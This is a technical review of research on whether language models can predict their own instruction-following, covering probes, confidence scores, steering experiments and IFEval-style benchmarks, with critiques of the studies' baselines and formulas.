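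More reasoning made GPT-OSS more accurate but harder to predict from the prompt, plausibly because more of the outcome then depends on text the model has yet to write. A small nonlinear network reached 0.76 at the high reasoning setting, so some of the information may still be present in a form a linear probe misses.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also had difficulty scores, derived from students' results, for 4,000 competition problems. Probes predicted human difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. The predictions of the model's success still identified its failures better than the human difficulty scores did, and using them to send each problem to a suitable model cut costs on the MATH set by up to 70% without losing accuracy.

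### A direction for following instructions

*Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2025), the companion to *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*, uses probes to study compliance. Heo and colleagues built a dataset, IFEval-simple, from five types of IFEval instruction: include certain keywords, avoid certain words, use a word a minimum number of times, include placeholders in square brackets, and end with an exact phrase. They paired every type with the same 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé or a joke about programmers, so that differences between tasks would not be mistaken for differences in compliance.

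They used Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and the chat versions of Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each model wrote one greedy response to every prompt, and the IFEval checkers labelled the responses. The researchers trained linear probes at three layers and three positions: the end of the prompt, the middle of the response and the end of the response.

To test generalization to unseen tasks, they trained on 70 tasks and tested on the other 30, with all five instruction types in both sets. AUROC at the end of the prompt ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. For unseen instruction types, they trained on four types and tested on the fifth, and average AUROCs fell to between 0.50 and 0.56. Widening the dataset to 23 types with 20 tasks each did not help, with averages of 0.44 to 0.57 and individual categories as low as 0.12 and as high as 0.94. Some of these extremes come from very few examples.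 The 0.94 was for Mistral's compliance with a ban on punctuation, which it obeyed only 6% of the time.

The probe's performance varied by position in a way that is hard to explain if its signal comes from checking the response. At the end of the response, where the activations could reflect a missing keyword or a forbidden word, AUROC was 0.72 to 0.86, no better than before the model had written anything. In the middle of the response, it was only 0.54 to 0.58. Heo and colleagues suggest that activations in the middle mostly concern the next token.

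They then tested whether the direction affects behaviour. As *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) notes, a probe can find a direction that the model itself makes no use of. The test, known as steering, adds a multiple of the probe's direction $D$ to the activations at the end of the prompt:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h+\alpha D$$

For comparison, the team also added random directions. The table gives the share of responses that followed the instruction:

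| Model | No change | Random direction | Probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Moving the activations along the probe's direction raised compliance by two to six percentage points without lowering GPT-4's ratings of task quality. Random directions lowered compliance in every model, so part of the gap between the last two columns comes from disturbing the activations at all. Moving along $-D$ was only slightly worse than moving in a random direction. Compliance was 0.54 against 0.56 for Mistral, and 0.60 against 0.63 for Phi-3. The direction therefore has only a weak influence on compliance.

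To interpret the direction $D$, Heo and colleagues took 20 prompts that ban certain words and swapped the task for a more or less familiar one, made the instruction easier, or rephrased the whole prompt without changing its meaning. They then measured how closely the resulting shift in activations lined up with $D$. In both Llama models, the shift from rephrasing lined up best. They conclude that $D$ tracks how a prompt is worded more than how difficult it is, which would explain why small changes in wording can make a model obey.

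This evidence is suggestive at most. The analysis compares directions and does not measure whether rephrasing the prompts changed compliance. Rephrasing can also slightly alter an instruction. In the study's example, a request to include the keywords "coding, Python, computer, experience" becomes one for "coding, Python, computer, or experience", which a reader could take as asking for any one of them.

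### Compliance or instruction type

Heo and colleagues conclude that models may be able to predict whether they will follow an instruction. But a probe can also succeed just by detecting a visible property of the prompt that correlates with whether the model follows the instruction. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that similar shortcuts in the questions inflated the scores of earlier probes for factual errors.

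In IFEval-simple the obvious shortcut is the instruction type. The models met the minimum word frequency in 86% to 100% of prompts, but avoided forbidden words in only 19% to 36% and ended with the exact phrase in 14% to 27%. A classifier that recognised the type and ignored everything else could give each prompt the success rate for its type. Its AUROC follows from the success rates that the study publishes:

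| Model | Probe, unseen tasks | Instruction type alone | Probe, unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

Instruction type alone predicts the outcome better than the probe does in all four models. The calculation assumes that the probe's AUROC pools the five types, as the design implies. It also uses success rates from all the tasks, including the test tasks, which gives the baseline a small advantage. But the gaps between types are large, and rates from the training tasks would put them in nearly the same order. Using the same 100 tasks for every instruction type controls for the task, but the instruction type can still predict the outcome.

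The failure on unseen types fits this explanation. When every test prompt has the same type, knowing the type cannot help rank them, and the probe's AUROC falls to about 0.5. Heo and colleagues offer another explanation, that each type has its own direction for compliance. To decide between the two, one could train a probe on some tasks within a single type and test it on others. An AUROC well above 0.5 among forbidden-word prompts alone would be evidence that the probe detects something beyond type.

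Steering cannot settle this, because a direction may change behaviour without ranking responses well, or rank them well without changing behaviour much. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second case. Models received contradictory instructions, one from the user and one in the system message, where a developer sets rules. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance with the system message only from 0.132 to 0.156. Steering along an average of four directions, each fitted to one kind of conflict, raised it to 0.530.

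### Three studies with stronger baselines

The same study compared its probes with a classifier given only each prompt's conflict, the style of each message, and which side gave which instruction. The benchmark has 41 conflicts, such as a reply in JSON (a structured data format) against one in plain prose. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best probe predicted which side the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5. The classifier without activations reached 0.80. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.5, as expected. In two other models, the best probes beat the same kind of baseline by 20 and 16 percentage points.

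This is better evidence for an internal signal than the companion study has, though the baseline could be stronger still. Suppose a model prefers prose to JSON, and so follows whichever of the system message and the user asks for prose. In other conflicts the preference may be reversed. The baseline cannot represent such preferences because it has one effect for each conflict and a single effect, shared by all 41, for which side gives which instruction. A separate success rate for each combination of the two might close some of the gap.

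Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, show that a probe's perfect score can be misleading. They took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, which test deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inference to the best explanation) respectively. A probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. After they removed what could be predicted from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance for three classes.

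But each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing the source also removes the label, and the result would be the same whether or not the model represented types of reasoning. The study therefore shows only that this design cannot distinguish these two cases, which is a weaker claim than the one in its title. Compliance data would have the same flaw if a model always obeyed one type of instruction and never another, and IFEval-simple comes fairly close to that.

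*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) tested probes for compliance with rules that a model had learned in training rather than from the prompt. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. Probes applied to the model's internal state at the end of the prompt then predicted which ingredients it would leave out for 100 new dishes. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time.

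The probe looks strong against a baseline that always gives the most common outcome across all five ingredients, which is right 65.0% of the time. Its lead shrinks to 6.4 points against a baseline that gives the most common outcome for each ingredient, which is right 77.4% of the time. All of that 6.4-point lead came from soy sauce and sugar. Agarwal points out that a probe could gain this lead by recognising the cuisine, since a Scandinavian salmon dish has no soy sauce whether or not it is banned. Asking the model which ingredients it would use predicted its behaviour better than the probe did, with 87.8% accuracy.

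The recipes behind the probe may come from a model that was not obeying the ban at all. According to the labels, garlic was missing from only 19% of recipes, whereas models trained with the two standard methods left out all five ingredients for about 90% of dishes.

### Controls for a compliance probe

A compliance probe should outperform a baseline that predicts from the success rate of each instruction type, and its AUROC should also be reported separately for each type. It should also be compared with other simple predictors, such as prompt length, the words of the prompt and the identity of the task. Paraphrases of the same prompt should not be divided between the training and test data, because the probe could then succeed by recognising the prompt. Testing on new wording and new instruction types shows how far the probe transfers. *PRISM* (2026) warns that probes may rely on superficial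 cues that fail when the data change.

Addressing Agarwal's salmon problem requires a version of each prompt without the constraint. A joke about programmers may contain no commas even if the prompt didn't ask for that, and a checker would pass it either way. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) studies unstated constraints with such paired prompts and with versions that add neutral filler of matching length. For a compliance probe, the pairs would show whether the score depends on the instruction or only on how often responses satisfy it by accident. The filler versions would show whether any extra sentence has the same effect.

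Steering experiments should compare the chosen direction with random ones. Sahoo and colleagues tested theirs against 20 random directions and reported a p-value of 0.286, which means that five of the 20 did at least as well. Output quality also needs checking, because broken text can pass a checker. In one of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' settings, 27.6% of responses passed the checks for following the system message, although 98.3% of all responses were repetition loops.

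The most direct control is to sample several responses to each prompt and keep only the prompts that produced both passes and violations. The task, wording and instruction type are identical for all responses to a prompt, so a probe cannot use them to tell passes from violations. A probe at the end of the prompt must score exactly 0.5 within each prompt, since it gives every response the same number. To score higher, a probe at the end of the response would have to detect something about the response text. Heo and colleagues' data do not allow this test, because each model wrote only one response to each prompt.

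## The first systematic test on instruction following

The companion study tested only probes, so it could not show whether they beat simpler methods. Heo and colleagues made that comparison in *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. To their knowledge, it was the first systematic evaluation of uncertainty estimates for compliance. They tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat. All four models came out in 2023 or 2024 and are small by current standards, so the results may not hold for newer systems.

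### Six methods on IFEval

The first experiment left out the probes. Each model wrote one greedy response to each of IFEval's 541 prompts, and the IFEval checkers labelled the responses. Three methods used the token probabilities of the response. The other three questioned the model. Verbalised confidence was a number from 0 to 9. For P(True), the model chose between "(A) Follow instructions" and "(B) Not follow instructions", and the score was the probability of A, either raw or normalised. These are the AUROCs, with the share of responses that complied in the last row:

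| Method | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Normalised P(True) | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Sequence probability | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Compliance rate | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

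Heo and colleagues give the AUROC range as 0.43 to 0.53 in their text, but five of the 24 values in their table are higher, including 0.61 for sequence probability with the larger Llama model. Their conclusion that the methods perform close to chance is still fair, since the mean of all 24 values is 0.50. With 541 prompts and a compliance rate of 57%, an uninformative score would have an AUROC between about 0.45 and 0.55 in 95% of tests, assuming the AUROC pools all the prompts. Seventeen of the 24 values lie in that range.

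Perplexity scored below 0.5 for every model, so it assigned slightly higher confidence to violations than to compliant responses, as in the earlier example of text without punctuation. No method or model was consistently best across instruction types.

### Length, task quality and obvious errors

Before building their own test, Heo and colleagues found three properties of the IFEval responses that could affect the scores but had little to do with compliance.

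One factor was response length. Sequence probability, which is not normalised for length, beat perplexity in all four models. Responses that broke an instruction tended to be longer in every model, so a score that falls with length had an advantage. Wrong responses were longer in all four models when the instruction concerned punctuation or how a response should start or end, but correct responses were often longer when it concerned required keywords, required content such as placeholders, or the language of the reply. This makes sense, because a longer response has more chances to use a forbidden comma but also to include a required word.

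Task quality also affected the scores. GPT-4 rated how well each response did its underlying task on a scale from 0 to 9, and the team used 8 as the threshold for high quality. They then averaged the confidence that Llama-2-7B stated in each group:

| | High task quality | Low task quality |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | 7.53 | 7.00 |
| Breaks the instruction | 7.42 | 6.64 |

Compliant but poor responses, such as "Objects in space around a star", got an average confidence of 7.00. Good responses that broke the instruction, such as the summary that names Earth and Mars, got 7.42. Better task quality raised confidence by 0.53 among compliant responses and by 0.78 among violations. Compliance raised confidence by only 0.11 among good responses and 0.36 among poor ones.

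Such small differences can reverse a ranking. The study reports spreads of 0.63 for the compliant but poor responses and 0.51 for the good violations. If these are standard deviations and the scores are roughly normal, a good violation gets higher confidence than a poor but compliant response about 70% of the time, so a test with only these two groups would give an AUROC of about 0.30. This would happen even though the model's stated confidence is slightly higher for compliant responses when task quality is equal.

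Heo and colleagues also argue that models differ in how obvious their mistakes are. If one model ignores instructions completely and another nearly follows them, the second has a harder job recognising its own failures, and a lower AUROC would not mean that it is worse at estimating uncertainty. To measure this, they had GPT-4 rate how well each response adhered to its instructions, again from 0 to 9:

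| Model | Correct responses | Wrong responses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 7.48 | 6.37 | 1.11 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6.10 | 5.12 | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.54 | 6.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.10 | 6.56 | 0.54 |

Heo and colleagues conclude that the errors of Llama-2-7B are subtler than those of Llama-2-13B. The ratings only weakly support this. The gap between the ratings of correct and wrong responses is 0.57 points smaller for the 7B model, but 0.38 of that comes from lower ratings for its correct responses and only 0.19 from higher ratings for its wrong ones. They also describe the 13B model as generally more accurate, but in their table its compliance rate is 57%, compared with 59% for the 7B model.

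The ratings may reflect GPT-4's ability to judge more than the severity of the errors. Individual ratings varied by about three points around each average, so GPT-4 must often have rated a violation as highly as a compliant response. If GPT-4 cannot count words, a response that exceeds a word limit by half would seem to it like a subtle error. Even so, comparing models on their own responses mixes how well they judge with how hard those responses are to judge.

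### Two new sets of responses

To deal with these problems, Heo and colleagues built two sets of responses to IFEval-style prompts and had every model score the same responses, so that the task was equally difficult for all of them. In both sets, they kept only responses whose task quality GPT-4 rated above 8 out of 9.

GPT-4 also wrote the responses in the Controlled set, with instructions to keep their lengths similar. The final set has 429 correct, 411 completely wrong and 381 subtly wrong responses. The Controlled-Easy test measures how well a method separates the correct responses from the completely wrong ones, and Controlled-Hard uses the subtly wrong ones instead.

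In one example, the task is to write a short résumé for a refinery operator with five years of experience in the chemical industry, using the keywords "friends" and "Hanson". The correct response mentions working with friends at Hanson Chemicals. The subtly wrong response mentions colleagues at Hanson Chemicals, so it lacks the keyword "friends". The completely wrong response contains neither keyword.

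This example also raises doubts about the controls. The completely wrong résumé has 21 words, while the other two have 37 each. It also gives the operator 10 years of experience instead of 5, a task error unrelated to the keywords. A model could therefore give this response low confidence without detecting that the keywords are missing. Heo and colleagues balanced the lengths across the whole set, and one example cannot show how common such flaws are. But if many of the completely wrong responses contain other mistakes, Controlled-Easy partly measures whether models can detect generally bad answers.

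The Realistic set consists of 369 correct and 345 wrong responses written by the four models under test and Llama-2-chat with 70 billion parameters. The team did not match these for length, so a method can still benefit from any difference in length between correct and wrong responses. The responses are realistic in origin, but the set leaves out the poor responses that users of these models would also receive.

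### Results

In this second experiment, Heo and colleagues added linear probes, which they trained on 70% of the responses and tested on the remaining 30%. They used activations from an early, a middle and the final layer, and the middle layers were usually the most informative. The table gives average AUROCs across instruction types:

| Responses and model | Verbalised confidence | Normalised P(True) | Perplexity | Sequence probability | Probe |
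|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, Llama-2-13B | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Easy, Llama-2-7B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Easy, Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Easy, Phi-3-mini | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Hard, Llama-2-13B | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Hard, Llama-2-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Hard, Mistral-7B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
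| Hard, Phi-3-mini | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Realistic, Llama-2-13B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Realistic, Llama-2-7B | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Realistic, Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Realistic, Phi-3-mini | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Raw P(True) and mean token entropy were weaker, with AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.56 and 0.43 to 0.57 across the three tests.

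When the violations were obvious, probes were the best method in every model, and asking the model usually worked better than token probabilities. For Phi-3-mini, normalising P(True) raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.72. Judged by the raw score alone, Phi-3-mini would have seemed hardly able to judge compliance.

When a response nearly followed the instruction, every method did badly. No probe scored above 0.58, and perplexity or normalised P(True) beat the probe in three of the four models. In the résumé example, the subtle error is that "colleagues" has replaced one required word in an otherwise suitable text. Lee et al. later found a similar weakness in newer judge models, which often marked a constraint as met when the response had met it only in part.

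The AUROC of verbalised confidence dropped to between 0.48 and 0.53 on realistic responses. The models could often tell when a GPT-4 response had ignored an instruction completely, but this helped little with the mistakes that models actually make. Heo and colleagues call normalised P(True) reliable on both the easy and the realistic responses, which is hard to accept because its AUROC on the realistic ones was only 0.51 to 0.56. Leaving probes aside, they also rank it second to sequence probability on the realistic responses for all four models, but for Mistral verbalised confidence did slightly better than normalised P(True).

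Sequence probability scored highest of the six original methods on realistic responses, at 0.61 to 0.63, but fell to between 0.42 and 0.52 on the two Controlled tests. This is good evidence that its advantage came from response length. It could still be useful for prompts that resemble IFEval's, but counting the words in each response might work just as well.

Suppose half of all responses comply, confidence is roughly normally distributed with the same spread for compliant and non-compliant responses, and an operator discards the half with the lowest confidence. Compliance among the remaining responses would rise from 50% to 52% with an AUROC of 0.53, to 59% with 0.63, and to 72% with 0.79. Even with the best probe on the easiest test, more than a quarter of the accepted responses would still violate an instruction.

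Heo and colleagues point out that small models often assess responses better than the larger Llama model, so size cannot be the only factor. Their data support this but do not show that being small helps, because Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini differ from the Llama models in training as well as size. Within the Llama family, the 13B model was better than the 7B model on the easy responses by both verbalised confidence and normalised P(True).

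### The ban on punctuation

Models followed punctuation instructions less often than any other type on IFEval: 24% of the time for Llama-2-7B, 17% for Mistral, 14% for Llama-2-13B and 10% for Phi-3-mini. Heo and colleagues describe the instruction as a ban on all punctuation, but IFEval's punctuation constraint bans only commas. They report that AUROC was nevertheless relatively high for this type, especially for verbalised confidence on the Controlled set. They suggest that because almost all training text has normal punctuation, this pattern overrides the instruction even when a model partly detects that it is failing.

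If so, failing to follow an instruction and failing to detect that failure would be separate problems. A model that detects its failure could rewrite its response or warn the user. The idea is plausible because finding a comma in a finished text should be easier than avoiding commas while writing it.

The evidence for this claim is weak. In Heo and colleagues' breakdown by instruction type, verbalised confidence on punctuation is only 0.01 to 0.02 above the average for Controlled-Easy. Probes at the middle layers score only 0.48 to 0.67 on punctuation in Controlled-Easy, well below their overall results. The values also converge down each column, as running averages would, so they may not be separate scores for each type.

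GPT-4 also wrote the Controlled responses, so high scores on them would show that a model can detect punctuation in another model's text. Testing whether it can detect its own failures would require responses it wrote itself. With Phi-3-mini, which complied only 10% of the time, such a test would need many more prompts to collect enough compliant responses.

### What the models had to judge

Heo and colleagues define verbalised confidence as the perceived likelihood that the response follows the instructions, but they prompt the model to rate its overall performance. A model that gives a vague summary a low score is answering correctly, even if the summary avoids every planet name as instructed. The wording of the prompt may therefore explain some of the effect of task quality on confidence. A prompt that named the constraint and told the model to ignore everything else would test this directly.

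The P(True) question is specifically about following instructions, but this narrower wording didn't always help, since verbalised confidence did better on the easy responses in three of the four models. The word "instructions" is also still ambiguous. A request to write a résumé is an instruction too, so a model might reasonably choose B for a résumé that has all the keywords but is badly written.

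Using the same responses for every model meant that each model had to judge text it mostly had not written. For verbalised confidence and P(True), a model might be better or worse at this than at assessing its own work. The change is more serious for token probabilities. When a model scores its own greedy response, the probabilities describe its choices at each step, but when Llama-2-7B scores a response by GPT-4, they also reflect how far GPT-4's style differs from its own. Perplexity had higher AUROCs on the Controlled set (0.53 to 0.62) than on IFEval (0.43 to 0.48), and this may depend partly on how GPT-4 writes when it is told to follow or break an instruction.

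### Were the probes better informed?

Heo and colleagues attribute the probes' lead to a gap between what a model represents internally and what it can express. But the probes also had an advantage over methods such as verbalised confidence and perplexity, because only the probes were trained on responses labelled as successes or failures.

Training on labels can improve even a simple score. Sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.42 for Phi-3-mini on the easy responses, so a classifier trained on labels could reverse it and reach about 0.58. It could also learn that longer responses are less likely to follow the instruction when commas are forbidden and more likely to when keywords are required. A fairer comparison for the probes would be a small classifier trained on length, perplexity and stated confidence, using the same 70% of the responses. Only the probes' remaining lead over that classifier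 would be evidence that the activations contain additional information.

On realistic responses, the probes' lead over sequence probability is small. They beat it by 0.03 AUROC in two models and by 0.09 in Phi-3-mini, but trailed it by 0.01 in Llama-2-7B. The test portion has only about 214 responses, so a pooled AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. Only the lead in Phi-3-mini is large enough to suggest a real difference.

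The easy responses provide stronger evidence that probes detect something useful. In the companion study, instruction type alone could have produced the probes' AUROCs, but the figures here are averages over instruction types, which rules this out. GPT-4 also wrote both correct and wrong responses to the same prompts, so a prompt's difficulty is a poor predictor of whether a response is correct. The AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.79 must therefore come mostly from the responses themselves.

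The probes may have detected something other than whether the responses complied. GPT-4 wrote the wrong responses on purpose, and text written to break an instruction may differ in other ways, such as the wrong number of years in the résumé. Training a probe on GPT-4's violations and testing it on other models' violations would show how much of the signal carries over. The Realistic set could be used for that test.

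### Small groups and missing measures

Some instruction types have fewer than 30 examples, so conclusions about those individual types are unreliable. With 15 correct and 15 wrong responses, random guessing would get an AUROC between about 0.29 and 0.71 in 95% of tests. Probes are tested on only 30% of the examples, which is nine out of 30. These small groups also count as much as the large ones in an unweighted average across types.

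Heo and colleagues report that models with higher compliance rates also had higher AUROCs on instructions about keywords and required content. The relation was weaker for instructions about the language of the reply, changes of case, and fixed openings or endings. This finding has the same problem, because with only four models, a strong correlation within one type of instruction can easily occur by chance.

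AUROC was the only measure of the estimates' quality, so the study shows little about calibration. The averages for Llama-2-7B suggest that it was overconfident. It rated otherwise good responses that broke their instructions an average of 7.42 out of 9, or 82% of the maximum. These ratings are not strictly comparable to probabilities, though.

Heo and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers a narrow range of instruction types and domains, and that the models may have seen similar tasks in training. Exposure to IFEval-style prompts could make models better at following instructions, at recognizing when they have followed them, or both, and the AUROCs alone don't show which.

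### Two formulas that do not match their names

The study prints two formulas that differ from the standard definitions. With $p_i$ as the probability of token $i$ in a response of $t$ tokens, it gives sequence probability as

$$\exp\Bigl\{-\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p_i\Bigr\}$$

The minus sign makes this the reciprocal of the sequence probability. Two tokens with probability 0.5 each have a joint probability of 0.25, but the formula gives 4. As a confidence score, the reciprocal would rank responses in reverse order and turn an AUROC of 0.61 into 0.39. The minus sign is probably a misprint. Heo and colleagues write that longer sequences generally have lower probabilities, which is true of the standard definition. That definition would also explain the AUROCs above 0.6 on realistic responses if wrong responses are longer.

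The formula for mean token entropy could matter more:

$$H=-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}p_i\log p_i$$

At each position, this includes only the token that appears in the response, not the rest of the vocabulary. A token with probability 0.9 then contributes 0.095 nats, while one with probability 0.01 contributes only 0.046, so the more surprising token would count as the more certain one.

If the team computed entropy this way, their AUROCs of 0.43 to 0.57 describe a different quantity, and the study never tested mean token entropy. If they used the standard definition and only shortened it in the paper, the results stand. The released code would show which definition they used.

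### Separating competence from compliance

Heo and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings to keep task quality constant. The metric in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, July 2026) does something similar without a judge. The model gets the same question twice, first with an instruction to give the usual answer and then with an instruction to give one that differs in a specified way. The second instruction asks for an incorrect option in multiple-choice questions, the opposite label in sentiment classification, and twice the correct answer in arithmetic.

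A model that ignores the second instruction gives the ordinary correct answer. Simply counting how often this happens would make weak models look obedient, because they often fail to find the correct answer in the first place. The instruction-following failure rate (IFFR) therefore counts only the questions that the model answered correctly under the standard instruction. With $y$ as the correct answer, and $\hat y^{s}$ and $\hat y^{ns}$ as the answers to the standard and non-standard instructions,

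$$\mathrm{IFFR}=P(\hat y^{ns}=y\mid \hat y^{s}=y)$$

Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and, when told not to, still gives the correct answer to 20 of those. Another answers only 20 correctly and repeats all 20 answers. If neither gives the correct answer to any other question under the second instruction, both ignored that instruction on 20 of the 100 questions, but the first has an IFFR of 25% and the second an IFFR of 100%.

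Farajidizaji and Raina tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, averaging over three wordings of each instruction. The table covers one dataset for each task, with standard accuracy followed by IFFR, both in per cent:

| Parameters | Reading comprehension | Sentiment of financial news | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.2 / 95.7 | 93.4 / 97.7 | 8.7 / 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 81.1 / 98.0 | 96.8 / 94.1 | 5.9 / 21.5 |
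| 4 billion | 90.6 / 80.7 | 94.8 / 32.5 | 48.3 / 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 92.8 / 25.1 | 93.9 / 57.3 | 78.3 / 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 95.0 / 4.2 | 99.5 / 2.4 | 97.0 / 17.7 |

The two abilities differ most clearly in the results for financial news. The models with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters all classified between 93% and 95% of the sentences correctly, so standard accuracy would barely distinguish them, but their failure rates were 98%, 33% and 57%. Larger models usually followed the unusual instruction more often, but on the arithmetic set the largest model failed more than three times as often as the 9-billion-parameter one.

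The arithmetic figures need more caution than the others. Any number other than the original answer counts as following the instruction, even a failed attempt at doubling, so a low IFFR shows only that the model did not give the usual answer. When there are only two sentiment labels, by contrast, a model that doesn't repeat the true label must have given the opposite one. The arithmetic set also has just 180 problems, and the 2-billion-parameter model solved about 11 of them per wording, so its 21.5% is based on very few cases.

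The same design could test whether uncertainty estimates predict which responses fail, which IFFR does not show because it only describes how often a model fails. A researcher could keep only the questions that a model answers correctly under the standard instruction, record its confidence under the non-standard one, and calculate the AUROC for predicting compliance. Because the model can answer all of these questions, ignorance of the answer could not explain low confidence. For multiple-choice questions, the study's program already reads the score of each option letter, so an estimate based on those scores would take almost no extra computation.

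That estimate might be misleading. If a small model has learned that the answer is B and cannot avoid choosing it, it will probably give B a high probability even when instructed to choose an incorrect option. That probability would reflect confidence that B is correct, although choosing B breaks the instruction. Farajidizaji and Raina did not measure confidence, so their results do not show whether this happens.

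### Newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the Controlled and Realistic tests on newer models, so the existing results still describe models that followed IFEval's instructions only 54% to 64% of the time. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports IFEval accuracies from 58.0% to 92.1% for open models, which puts the models Heo and colleagues tested near or below the bottom of that range.

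The original test would be harder to repeat with a model that follows instructions better. A model with 92.1% accuracy would violate the instructions in only about 43 of IFEval's 541 prompts. An uninformative score could then have an AUROC from about 0.41 to 0.59, compared with 0.45 to 0.55 in the original experiment. The remaining violations might also be subtler, like those in Controlled-Hard, where every method struggled. Testing a current model properly would require more prompts or harder constraints.

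Arana and colleagues ran the closest test on newer models, but it is not a replication because it used different prompts and a score that depends on the checker's own verdicts. It was also limited by the shortage of failures, since GPT-4o broke none of the constraints. Across all three tasks, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.643 (95% confidence interval 0.514 to 0.768). Arana and colleagues attribute the interval's width to the model's small number of errors.

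## Instructions with several parts, changed wording or many steps

Most of the compliance tests described so far used prompts with one to three clear constraints, each in a single wording. Ordinary requests often have more parts, and two users may word the same request differently. People also give instructions to agents, systems that use a language model and tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps.

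### Several constraints in one response

Suppose a prompt has five constraints and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of meeting all five is $0.95^5$, or 0.77. Without independence, the individual chances $p_i$ only confine the joint chance to a range:

$$\max\Bigl(0,\;1-\sum_{i}(1-p_i)\Bigr)\;\le\;P(\text{all met})\;\le\;\min_i p_i$$

If a model has a 0.95 chance of meeting each of five constraints, its chance of meeting all five can be from 0.75 to 0.95. It is lowest when no two failures occur in the same response, because the five 5% chances of failure then add up to 25%, and highest when the failures always occur together. At 0.80 each, the range is 0 to 0.80, and the chance would be 0.33 if the failures were independent.

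Failing one constraint can make failing another more or less likely. A response that stops too early may lack its closing phrase, its postscript and several required keywords, so these failures tend to occur together. But leaving out keywords also makes a response shorter, which helps it meet a low word limit. Even perfectly calibrated estimates for each constraint are therefore not enough to calculate the chance that a response meets all of them. If each of five constraints has a 0.95 chance of being met, multiplying those values gives 0.77, but the true chance is 0.95 if the constraints are always met or missed together.

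Five models had difficulty meeting several constraints at once in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025). To build training data, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues collected the models' responses to prompts with up to five constraints. The models met every constraint in only 6% to 26% of cases. Of the fully compliant responses, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and 2% were to prompts with five, although these shares also depend on how many prompts of each kind the set contained.

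A single score for the whole response also doesn't show which constraint is in doubt. Suppose one response has a confidence of 0.95 on each of five constraints, and another has 0.99 on four and 0.80 on the fifth. Both have an average of 0.95 and a product of 0.77. If a person checks the fifth constraint in the second response and finds that it holds, the product for the other four is 0.96. The same check on any one constraint in the first response leaves 0.81. A method has to give one number per constraint to show the person which one to check, as Lee and colleagues' benchmark does with its labels for judge models.

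### Cousin prompts

Small changes to a request can affect whether a model follows even one constraint. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, published at the computational-linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, reports a pilot test with 48 IFEval prompts about word counts. The researchers varied the number from 50 to 800 in steps of ten and combined each number with "at least", "at most" and "around", for a total of 10,944 prompts. Qwen3-8B's results changed sharply with the number. Raising a maximum from 600 words to 610 could turn many passes into failures, even though the higher maximum is easier to meet.

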